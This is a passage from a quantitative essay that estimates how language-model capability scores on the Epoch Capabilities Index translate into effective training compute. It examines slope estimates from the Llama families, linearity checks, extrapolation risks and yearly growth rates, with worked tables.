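| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
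| Mean of the three | 0.168 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, distilled models allowed | 0.15 | 3.6 | – |
| Mean of all four | 0.1625 | 3.9 | – |
| All models together | 0.22 | 5.2 | – |

The refits for the two older families are over 40% steeper than the published values. The two fits used different data, and the older table was somewhat smaller, with 1,123 scores from 147 models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are in almost the same place in both fits, relative to the two models that set the scale, so the fits differ mostly at the bottom of the scale, where the small LLaMA models are.

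Ho and colleagues report four models in each of the three main families, so the average of 0.168 is based on only twelve points. Meta released Llama 3.1 in just three sizes, so the fourth point in that family is presumably a related release or a second version of one size.

### The low value for Llama 3.1

Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 has a k of only 0.12. They trusted this estimate less than the other two, but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. To their knowledge, Meta had not distilled the smaller models.

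However, Meta reports that it used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. This passes on some of the benefit of the large model's compute, though it may not be distillation in the strict sense. In Epoch AI's older table, the Llama 3.1 entries are the "Instruct" versions, which include post-training, whereas the LLaMA and Llama 2 entries are base models with only pre-training. The published k may therefore be based on two families before post-training and one after it.

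The effect would have to be large. Compute rises 53-fold from the 8B model to the 405B model, or by 4.0 in natural logarithms. If the true k were 0.19, the average of the two older families, help from the flagship would have to raise the 8B model by about 0.28 raw units (6.6 ECI points) relative to the 405B model to lower the measured k to 0.12.

A gain of that size is possible. DeepSeek trained a Llama model further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, scores 9 points more than Llama 3.3 70B. But R1 was a much stronger teacher than Llama 3.1 405B.

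Small models may also have gained more from better data. When Meta tested adding the GSM8K training problems to the final stage of pre-training, the 8B model improved by 24% on the benchmark and the 405B model hardly improved. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for the released models, but it gave extra weight to high-quality code and mathematics in that final stage.

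The largest model may also be weak for its compute. The score rises by 4.6 ECI points per unit of ln(F) from 8B to 70B, but by only 1.4 from 70B to 405B. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argued that Meta had made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute. The poster replied that the model looked right on trend in his data, which used a different index. Alternatively, the line may flatten at high compute, which the check on linearity examines.

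Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 405B model on about 39. This difference should make k too high, so long training of the small models can't explain a low k.

Leaving out Llama 3.1 raises the mean from 0.168 to 0.19, which cuts the compute equivalent of a 40-point lead to about a third of its previous value. But Llama 3.1 is the only one of the three families that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is the best evidence about large training runs. The reasonable course is to keep it and report results with and without it.

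### Fitting all models together

Another approach is to ignore families and fit one line through every model with a compute estimate, which provides far more data. Ho and colleagues used this method and got a k of 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24, but warned that it probably overestimates k.

The bias follows from the formula for a least-squares slope. Each model's score is k × ln(F) + b, and b differs between recipes. A line through all the models has the slope

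pooled k = k + cov(b, ln F) / var(ln F)

The covariance is positive if models with more compute also tend to have better recipes. This is likely, because both have improved over time.

Suppose the true k is 0.168. A developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and, a year later, another with 10²⁵ FLOP and a recipe that adds 0.30 to the score. The extra compute adds 0.168 × 2.3 ≈ 0.39, so the total gain is 0.69. If we fit a line through the two models, we attribute the whole gain to compute and get a slope of 0.69/2.3 = 0.30, almost twice the true value.

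The bias in the full dataset is smaller because developers also release small models with new recipes. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a pooled k of 0.22 implies that a model with ten times the compute came out only about five months later on average. If enough of the latest releases were efficient small models, the covariance could even become negative and bias k downwards. The interval around 0.22 is narrow because the dataset contains many models, which doesn't rule out bias in either direction.

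Ho and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of adding the release date to the regression. Their results imply a k of about 0.12. This is the yearly rise in score at fixed compute, 0.37, divided by ln(20), because the compute needed for a given score falls twentyfold each year. But compute and date rise together, so the regression can't easily separate their effects. It also assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time, an assumption described as "clearly false" in the newsletter post from Epoch AI. If the developers with the best recipes also use the most compute, some of the upward bias remains.

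The family average of 0.168 is about halfway between these two estimates. This mildly supports the average, because the two methods have different weaknesses, although they use overlapping data.

### Newer candidate families

Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of k for the ECI. Token counts are public for several recent open models, but none of the obvious candidates is a clearly better reference than the Llama families.

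Alibaba's Qwen3 is the most promising family. *ÜberWeb* lists Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 36 trillion tokens, and puts their training compute at 3.7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is less than a fivefold range, so errors of 2 ECI points in the top and bottom scores would cause an error of about 1.8 points in k. Including larger Qwen3 models would reduce this error. An analyst would also have to check whether the small models were distilled from the large ones, since Ho and colleagues could include Qwen 2.5 only by allowing distilled models.

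DatologyAI's own models in *ÜberWeb* have 3 and 8 billion parameters and were each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Two sizes are enough to estimate a slope, but not to check whether the relationship is linear. *ÜberWeb* also lists SmolLM3 and Granite 4.0, but only at one size each. Gemma 3 was distilled from a teacher model, whose compute would also have to be accounted for.

Benchmark coverage is another obstacle. Epoch AI says in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritizes frontier models, so results for small models are patchier. Closed models are no substitute because their developers rarely disclose compute. A research group could fill the gap by running a dozen or so suitable benchmarks on every size of one open model family. This would require no new training and would also keep the test conditions the same across models.

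All the families with public compute figures are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of such models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If this raises every member's score equally, k is unaffected, but S₀ will be too high and the compute equivalents of closed models too low.

### Families with chat or reasoning training

Post-training for chat can change k if it helps some sizes more than others. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both have 8B and 70B versions, and Epoch AI's older table scores the chat-trained version of each. Between the two releases, the 8B model's score fell from 116.4 to 115.6 and the 70B model's rose from 121.8 to 125.6. The slope between the two sizes therefore went from 2.5 to 4.6 ECI points per unit of ln(F), even though pre-training compute was about the same. Base models are safer for measuring the effect of compute,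 as long as the benchmarks don't depend on following instructions.

Heavy reasoning training is harder to handle. DeepSeek-R1 scores 138.0, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, scores 132.4. Scores also depend on thinking time during use. With the same training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with it. If every size in a family gained equally, only the offset b would rise. If large models gained more, k would rise too, and would then depend on how long the models were allowed to think.

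The compute is also harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, and the rule of thumb applied to the pre-training tokens leaves out the compute this takes. If a developer uses proportionally more of that compute on the large models, the listed range of compute is too narrow and k comes out too high.

If the reference family has no reasoning training, the gains from reasoning count as part of the efficiency gain. This is appropriate for measuring how much recipes have improved since 2023. It also makes a large difference. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

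### Which anchor suits which question

- To ask what a 2023 recipe would need, use LLaMA or Llama 2 for the level and the average of their slopes for k.
- For the compute that a well-documented 2024 recipe would need, use a point on Llama 3.1's fitted line. Give one answer with its own k and another with the average of all three families.
- To estimate a developer's undisclosed training compute, choose a level anchor with a similar recipe and a similar score, so that k has little influence.
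- To compare two new models with each other, take the ratio of their equivalents. Only k is needed.
- To measure progress since reasoning models appeared, use a reasoning family, with all its training compute counted and the same thinking budget for every size.
- To reproduce the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, use 0.168 with their raw scores, and repeat the calculation with 0.12 and 0.20. The pooled value of 0.22 is useful as a high-end check.

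## Check that the score rises in a straight line with log compute

Using a single value of k assumes that, within one recipe, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, so score plotted against log compute is a straight line. It also assumes that a better recipe raises the line without changing its slope. Either assumption can fail alone, because two straight lines can have different slopes and two curves can stay the same horizontal distance apart.

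If the reference line bends, the equivalent is wrong, because the formula usually extends that line far beyond the largest model in the family. If the new recipe has a different slope, a single model's equivalent is still right, but we can't use it to infer how efficient the recipe is at other sizes.

### Why a logistic scale removes one bend

Raw accuracy can't rise in a straight line with log compute for long. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. This rise must slow as accuracy approaches 100%.

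The logistic equation accounts for this shape. Substituting the recipe's line, S = k × ln(F) + b, into the equation for a benchmark with slope α and difficulty D gives

expected score = σ(αk × ln(F) + α(b − D))

This is an S-curve in log compute. If s is the accuracy, the gain for each unit of ln(F) is αk × s(1 − s). At 90% accuracy the gain is about a third of what it was at 50%, and at 99% it is 4%. Taking log-odds straightens the curve:

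ln(s/(1 − s)) = αk × ln(F) + α(b − D)

The index divides out α and adds back D, which leaves a line with slope k. This removes the bend that comes from running out of questions to get right. Other causes of bending could remain, so straightness still needs testing.

### The evidence for a straight line

Ho and colleagues plotted score against training compute for all their models and described the rise as apparently linear. This is weak evidence for a straight line because the plot mixes models trained with different recipes. If scores leveled off at high compute within each recipe, but the largest models also used the newest recipes, the combined plot could still look straight. They acknowledge in a footnote that the relationship might not be linear.

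In an earlier study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated scores in a few numbers, and the first of these numbers captured nearly 80% of the variation. Within families whose models shared a training recipe, that number rose linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. They then expressed other models' capabilities in Llama 2 FLOP, the same conversion described here.

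However, an R² above 0.9 is weak evidence of a straight line. The squared scores in the earlier example (0.16, 0.64 and 1.44) have an R² of 0.98 against log compute, yet they gave an answer a hundred times too high. The first component is also a weighted average of raw percentages, so it ought to bend near the top. It looked straight, which suggests that most of the families were in the middle of their S-curves or had too few models for a bend to show.

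More recently, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a scale much closer to the ECI's in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. They fitted a logistic equation to individual questions, using 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from 10 benchmarks. They report that ability rises linearly with log compute, with a separate slope and offset for each model. They prefer to measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct choice, which changes more smoothly with scale than the number of correct answers. They studied only pre-training, so their result is better evidence about base models like LLaMA than about models with heavy reasoning training.

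Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the straight line against a more flexible alternative in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For six benchmarks, they estimated the accuracy that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. One version put a straight line in log compute inside a logistic function, and the other replaced the line with a flexible rising curve. The two had almost identical prediction errors on models released after the fitting period. The straight-line version was slightly better calibrated. The share of models below its boundary missed the 98% target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the flexible version.

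This is good evidence against a large bend, but it describes the best of many recipes at each compute level, so it could miss a bend in any one recipe. The test also covered only compute levels found in both the earlier and the later models.

### A rival curve

The best-controlled experiments point to a slight bend. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple with a standard Transformer design. For a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, they found that

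−ln(Q) = A / Cᵅ

Here Q is accuracy on a benchmark, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark (this α is unrelated to the benchmark slope in the ECI). When fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the formula predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points.

To compare this with the ECI's assumption, we can convert Q to log-odds and differentiate with respect to ln(C). The slope is α × (−ln Q)/(1 − Q), which is 2.6α at 10% accuracy, 1.4α at 50% and 1.05α at 90%. A logistic scale treats the rise from 10% to 50% and the rise from 50% to 90% as equal steps. Under the Apple formula, if the first rise requires multiplying compute by 10, the second requires multiplying it by 37.

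The prediction test used a more flexible formula with a break in it as the competitor, so the experiment did not show that a logistic curve fits worse. Under the Apple formula, −ln(−ln Q) rises linearly with ln(C), so an index based on that transformation would have straight lines where the ECI's lines bend a little. Both curves can fit the same scores reasonably well and still give different predictions far beyond the range of those scores.

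### What four models can show

Most reference families have three or four models. That is enough to estimate an average slope and to notice a large departure from a straight line, but not to detect a moderate bend.

In the worked fit to LLaMA, the straight line has an R² of 0.994, but the slope between successive model sizes keeps falling. It is 7.0 ECI points per unit of ln(F) from 7B to 13B, 6.4 from 13B to 33B and 4.3 from 33B to 65B. Adding a squared term gives a curvature of −0.7, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with a strong downward bend, no bend or an upward bend.

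The line and the parabola differ by less than a point within the family's range but diverge quickly outside it. The line reaches 125 points, roughly GPT-4's score, at 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is eight times the compute of LLaMA-65B. The parabola peaks at about 118. It isn't a serious forecast, because nobody expects a recipe to get worse with more compute, but four data points can't rule out a curve that levels off soon after the last of them.

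More measurements over a short range of compute may not show whether the score rises in a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve in log compute to scores during reinforcement learning, and both described the observed range well.

Llama 3.1 covers a wider range, and its slope falls by more than two-thirds above the 70B model. But this drop would disappear if the 70B model scored about 3 points lower. The model beats the Llama 3 model of the same size by more than that, 3.8 points, so a difference in post-training could explain the whole drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence that compute has diminishing returns on the ECI scale.

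### What could still bend the line

**Small models near chance.** A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a test with four options, but the equation in the 2025 paper allows scores to fall to zero. Suppose three models know the answers to 2%, 10% and 50% of the questions and guess the rest. They score 26.5%, 32.5% and 62.5%. In log-odds, guessing shrinks the gap between the two weaker models from 1.7 to 0.3, but the gap between the two stronger ones only from 2.2 to 1.2. This flattens the bottom of the line, so k comes out too small if the family includes models near chance.

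Krajewski and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the chance score and rescaling the remainder to run from 0 to 1. They also left out runs within 5 percentage points of chance because the results were noisy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) similarly starts most of its fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because including early training makes them less stable. Both exclusions are sensible, but the resulting curves apply only above the cut-offs.

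**Data limits.** Scaling up LLaMA-65B's recipe to a thousand times the compute, with the same number of tokens per parameter, would take about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many tokens, or some 44 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. A developer without enough new text would have to repeat some. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an earlier formula in which each repetition adds less than the one before. As D unique tokens are repeated, the effective amount of data approaches a limit of D × (1 + R), where R is a constant. Compute keeps growing with every pass, so the line flattens.

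**A changing ratio of tokens to parameters.** The Apple formula applies only when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. When it varies, Krajewski and colleagues use separate terms for parameters and data, and training compute alone no longer determines accuracy. Llama 3.1's 8B model has by far the most training tokens per parameter in its family, so it probably falls furthest below the best score possible with its compute. This makes the first step up in size look steeper than the next, even if the recipe's best possible scores lie on a straight line.

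**Ceilings below 100%.** Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can reach on some benchmarks. Reinforcement learning may also impose limits, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits a separate maximum pass rate for each training recipe. If a recipe can't get beyond 80% on a benchmark, its log-odds there will approach 1.39 as compute increases but never exceed it.

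### When a new recipe has a different slope

Now suppose that both lines are straight but not parallel. The old recipe follows S = k × ln(F) + b and the new one follows S = k′ × ln(F) + b′. A model trained with compute F on the new recipe has an old-recipe equivalent E, where

k × ln(E) + b = k′ × ln(F) + b′

Solving for E and dividing by F gives the multiplier M, the factor by which the new recipe is more efficient:

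M = E/F = exp((b′ − b)/k) × F^(k′/k − 1)

If k′ = k, the power of F is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If k is 0.168 and k′ is 0.20, the power is 0.19, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.19, or about 1.55. Over three orders of magnitude it rises 3.7-fold without any new idea. (Counting tenfold steps in the old recipe's compute instead gives a factor of 1.45 per step, because the same score takes different amounts of compute on the two lines.)

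The table assumes that the old recipe has k = 0.168 and that the new one is six times as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP. The other two slopes are the lowest and highest that Ho and colleagues found in a single family.

| Compute used with the new recipe | k′ = 0.12 | k′ = 0.168 | k′ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 22× | 6× | 2.5× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 12× | 6× | 3.9× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6× | 6× | 6× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1× | 6× | 9.3× |
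| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6× | 6× | 14× |

Lines with different slopes also cross. With k′ = 0.20, the new recipe is worse than the old one below about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer who tested it only on very small models would reject it.

A compute equivalent calculated for one model thus gives the recipe's multiplier only at the compute that model used. A claim such as "six times as efficient" should therefore include the amount of compute, as in "six times as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP".

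### Do new recipes tilt the line?

Some algorithmic improvements probably do change the slope. The clearest case is the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, though the evidence comes from small experiments. Ruan and colleagues give each model family its own slope. They also compared two techniques used after training, and found that on GSM8K the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning) grew more with scale than the benefit of self-consistency (taking the most common of several answers). For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* as showing that better algorithms change the slope of the training curve.

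The slope can also fall. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A recipe made of such changes would have a smaller slope than its predecessor.

It is much less clear whether the slope of the ECI's lines has changed overall. If newer recipes have steeper lines, scores at a fixed level of compute should rise faster over time when that level is high than when it is low. Ho and colleagues measured this in narrow bands of training compute. The median gain was 0.3 raw units a year in the bands between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.5 in the next order of magnitude and 0.3 in the one after that. Two bands above 10²⁶ FLOP gave 1.2, but each contained only three models. The gains don't rise steadily with compute, and Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test the question properly, so they assume the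 lines are parallel for lack of a better option.

### Checks to run on a reference family

The first check is to plot the residuals, the actual scores minus the fitted ones, against ln(F). Random scatter is consistent with a straight line. An arch, with negative values at both ends and positive ones in the middle, suggests that the trend flattens, and a U shape suggests that it steepens. LLaMA's residuals of −0.3, +0.2, +0.7 and −0.5 ECI points form an arch, but errors in the scores could easily have produced it.

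The next step is to refit the line without the smallest model, and again without the largest. For LLaMA, k is 5.8 points without the 7B model and 6.6 without the 65B model. A lead of 40 points converts to about 1,000 times the compute with the first value and 430 times with the second, which is tolerable for this method. Llama 3.1's k varies much more, from 1.4 without the smallest model to 4.6 without the largest, so a lead of only 20 points could mean a factor of 1.6 million or a factor of 77. That family can't support a long extrapolation by itself.

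Comparing the slopes of an old family and a new one, together with their intervals, tests for tilt. LLaMA's k of 6.1 and Llama 3.1's k of 3.2 look very different. But Llama 3.1 has only three models, and its 95% interval runs from about −8 to 15 points, so the comparison can't establish that the slope has changed. The families should also overlap in compute where possible. If one ends where the other begins, a difference between their slopes could come from a new recipe or from a bend that both recipes share. LLaMA and Llama 3.1 have this problem, since the largest LLaMA model used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and the smallest Llama 3.1 model used 7.2 × 10²³.

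### Beyond the largest model

Every plot of the fitted line should mark the lowest and highest training compute in the family. Llama 2 ranges from 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to roughly ten times that, while Llama 3.1 reaches about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Of the models in the three families behind the average k of 0.168, only Llama 3.1 70B and 405B provide data above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the average gives them no extra weight.

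The compute equivalents of current models are far outside this range. With Llama 3.1's slope, GPT-5's score of 150 converts to between 1.3 × 10²⁸ and 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, depending on the level anchor. That is 340 to 950 times the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Developers have made predictions over a similar range of compute. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with about a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI controlled the training recipe and could train as many small models as it needed. It also predicted only one benchmark, by fitting a power law to the logarithm of the pass rate, so its success doesn't show that ECI scores keep rising in a straight line with log compute over the same range.

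If the slope k beyond the largest model is half its value within the family, the exponent for that stretch doubles and the compute factor is squared, so an extrapolation of 340 times becomes one of about 116,000 times. Data limits and ceilings would both flatten the line at high compute, making the straight-line estimate too low. Small models that score near chance pull the fitted k down, which inflates every compute equivalent above the family.

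It is more cautious to split such a result at the end of the measured range, into 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a further factor of 340 that assumes the line stays straight. A second estimate that uses a lower k only beyond that range shows readers how much of the answer comes from that assumption.

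## Convert scores and yearly gains into effective compute

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a good one to work by hand, because both scores and k can come from the same fit. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 a raw score of 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, 2.65. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. With the average k of 0.168, the conversion takes four steps:

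1. Subtract the scores: 2.65 − 1.60 = 1.05.
2. Divide by k: 1.05 / 0.168 = 6.25.
3. Take the exponential: exp(6.25) ≈ 520.
4. Multiply by the reference compute: 520 × 2 × 10²⁵ ≈ 10²⁸ FLOP.

GPT-4's recipe would therefore have needed about 10²⁸ FLOP to match GPT-5, if its score kept rising linearly with the log of compute that far. With Llama 2's k of 0.20, the factor falls to about 190 and the compute needed to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With Llama 3.1's k of 0.12, the factor rises to about 6,300 and the compute needed to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

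The table repeats the calculation for other models in the 2025 paper. The range runs from k = 0.20 to k = 0.12.

| Model | Raw score | Factor over GPT-4 | Range | Equivalent, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 3.5× | 2.9–5.8× | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 18× | 12–59× | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 28× | 16–110× | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |
| o1 | 2.28 | 57× | 30–290× | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
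| o3 | 2.51 | 230× | 95–2,000× | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 520× | 190–6,300× | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

Equal steps in score multiply effective compute by equal factors. Ho and colleagues describe o1-mini as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The full jump is a factor of 520, so half of it is a factor of about 23 (the square root of 520), which is close to o1-mini's factor of 28.

A 10% error in k changes the factor of 520 about twofold. If the true k is 10% lower, at 0.151, the exponent rises to 6.94 and the factor to about 1,040. If it is 10% higher, the factor falls to about 290. An error of 0.05 in one of the raw scores would change the factor by only about a third. An error in GPT-4's training compute would change the 10²⁸ figure but not the factor of 520.

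### ECI points per tenfold increase in compute

A tenfold increase in compute raises ln(F) by 2.303, so it raises the score by 2.303 × k, or 0.387 raw units at k = 0.168. One raw unit is about 23.8 ECI points, so a tenfold increase adds about 9 points at k = 0.168, 11 at k = 0.20 and 6.6 at k = 0.12.

If the time-horizon line in the 2025 paper and the compute line both hold, a model trained with ten times the compute and the same training recipe can complete tasks about four times as long.

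A weakness of the 9-point figure is that it applies a k from the 2025 fit to scores that Epoch AI has since refitted with more data. Epoch AI's September 2026 table includes the Llama families, so we can remeasure their slopes with the same least-squares formula and compute figures.

| Family | k in the 2025 paper, ECI points | k from the September 2026 scores | Points per tenfold, 2025 | Points per tenfold, September 2026 |
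|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4.29 | 5.32 | 9.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 | 4.76 | 5.48 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.86 | 3.48 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.76 | 9.2 | 11.0 |

All three slopes are steeper than the published ones. The new mean happens to equal Llama 2's published k of 0.20, converted to points.

The refit lowers the factor in the GPT-4 example from 520 to about 150, although neither model changed. In the September table, GPT-4 scores 126.2, which is 23.8 points below GPT-5 instead of 25, and dividing by 4.76 gives an exponent of 5.0. I would use 4.76 with the September scores, since they share a scale, and keep 4.0 as a second value because the small LLaMA models have such wide score intervals that the new slopes could easily change again.

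### The newest frontier scores

GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 167 at its release in September 2026, just after Epoch AI froze the data for the September table. The score and the slopes therefore come from slightly different editions. This difference is tolerable because a one-point mismatch changes the answer by only about a quarter.

Astra is 40.8 points above GPT-4. The table converts that lead into effective compute using five values of k. The last column compares each result with the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's run for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

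| Source of k | k, ECI points | Factor over GPT-4 | Equivalent, FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 2025 paper | 2.86 | 1,600,000× | 3.2 × 10³¹ | 64,000× |
| Llama 3.1, September 2026 | 3.48 | 120,000× | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000× |
| Mean, 2025 paper | 4.00 | 27,000× | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | 1,100× |
| Mean, September 2026 | 4.76 | 5,300× | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 210× |
| Llama 2, September 2026 | 5.48 | 1,700× | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 69× |

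The choice of k changes the answer by a factor of almost a thousand, but the choice of level anchor matters far less here. Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0 and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure much better documented than GPT-4's. Using it as the anchor with k = 4.76 also gives 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The 10²⁹ equivalent describes a hypothetical model trained with GPT-4's recipe, so its gap from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ doesn't mean that OpenAI secretly used hundreds of times as much compute as xAI. If OpenAI used about as much compute for Astra as xAI used for Grok 4, Astra's recipe is about 210 times as efficient as GPT-4's, again with k = 4.76. If it used ten times as much, the recipe is about 21 times as efficient. Either figure would also include the effects of any bend in the reference line and any uncounted compute.

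A model's compute equivalent only loosely tracks the compute used to train it. Grok 4 scores 146.9, about 3 points below GPT-5, so GPT-5's equivalent is roughly twice as large. But Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4.

We can also express the gap in years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would grow from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁹ in a little over three years, and to 5.4 × 10²⁹ in over four. Since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, developers who had kept GPT-4's recipe would reach Astra's score in late 2028 or late 2029, assuming they could find enough data.

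Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which may come from a different fitting method than the scores in the September table. Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian fit on 4 November, according to its publication list, *Our latest work*. The September table predates the switch, and its intervals come from refitting to 500 resampled versions of the data (bootstrap samples). The publication list also indicates that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores in mid-November, but it doesn't give the scores.

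Taken at face value, a score of 174 converts to 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with k = 4.76, over four times Astra's equivalent. It would also be a high score for the date. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended beyond the September data, is at 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. I would treat the conversion of 174 as provisional until the score, the reference and the slope are all available from one Bayesian table.

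### Yearly growth

If the frontier score rises by g each year, the equivalent after t years is F₀ × exp(g × t / k), and so

yearly growth in effective compute = exp(g / k)

The reference model drops out, leaving only g and k.

Ho and colleagues find that the frontier score rose by 0.55 raw units a year. Dividing by 0.168 gives 3.27, so effective compute grew by a factor of exp(3.27), or about 26, each year. In the table below, the yearly gains come from the named sources, and the growth factors are calculated from those gains.

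| Trend | Gain per year | Growth at k = 4.00 points (0.168 raw) | At 4.76 (0.20) | At 2.86 (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, whole period | 0.55 raw (13.1 points) | 26× | 16× | 98× |
| Ho and colleagues, before April 2024 | 0.352 raw (8.4 points) | 8× | 6× | 19× |
| Ho and colleagues, after April 2024 | 0.689 raw (16.4 points) | 60× | 31× | 310× |
| Epoch AI, before April 2024 | 8 points | 7× | 5× | 16× |
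| Epoch AI, after April 2024 | 15 points | 43× | 23× | 190× |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning models | 6 points | 4× | 4× | 8× |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | 14 points | 33× | 19× | 130× |

The gain of 0.55 is also uncertain, though less so than k. Its 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.67, which corresponds to growth of 15× to 54× at k = 0.168.

For the last row, 19× is a better central figure than 33×, because the 14 points a year and the slope of 4.76 both come from the September data. The individual families' September slopes give 13× to 56×. The 19× figure is within the range of 10–30× a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is mildly reassuring, though both ranges are so wide that agreement was likely.

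This is total growth, so it includes the roughly fivefold yearly rise in physical compute. That rise has to be removed before the rest can be used to estimate gains from better methods or data.

### The April 2024 change of pace

A yearly figure depends heavily on the start date, because the frontier score has risen faster since about April 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier scores and estimated the breakpoint from the data. The slope after April 2024 was 1.95 times the slope before. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the rate of gain rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year at the same date.

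Growth factors exaggerate changes in the yearly gain. When the yearly gain is 1.9 times as large, the growth factor is raised to the power 1.9, so 7.4× a year becomes about 43×. A reader who sees only the growth factors might conclude that progress became six times as fast, when the score was rising only 1.9 times as fast.

The first analysis can't establish whether the break is real. Ho and colleagues counted an acceleration as detected only if the slope at least doubled, so the 1.95-fold increase fell just short. When they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

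Other measures also suggest that progress accelerated. Epoch AI reports that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40%, though in October 2024 rather than April. In a fuller study, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task, and the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could have gone unnoticed. I think a real acceleration is likely, but its size and exact date are much less certain. The slope before the break is less reliable than the slope after it, because Epoch AI had to extend its capability index back to December 2021 to measure it and warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

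Epoch AI also split the trend by type of model instead of by date, which gives the last two rows of the growth table. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reasoning line starts with o1-mini in September 2024. The two lines overlap for several months, so Epoch AI didn't have to choose a single break date, but it did have to classify every model as reasoning or non-reasoning. It counts all models released after GPT-4.5 as reasoning models.

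The slope of a line between two record-setting models is even more sensitive to the start date. The following rates all end with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026, and use k = 4.76.

| Starting model | Release | ECI | Points per year | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
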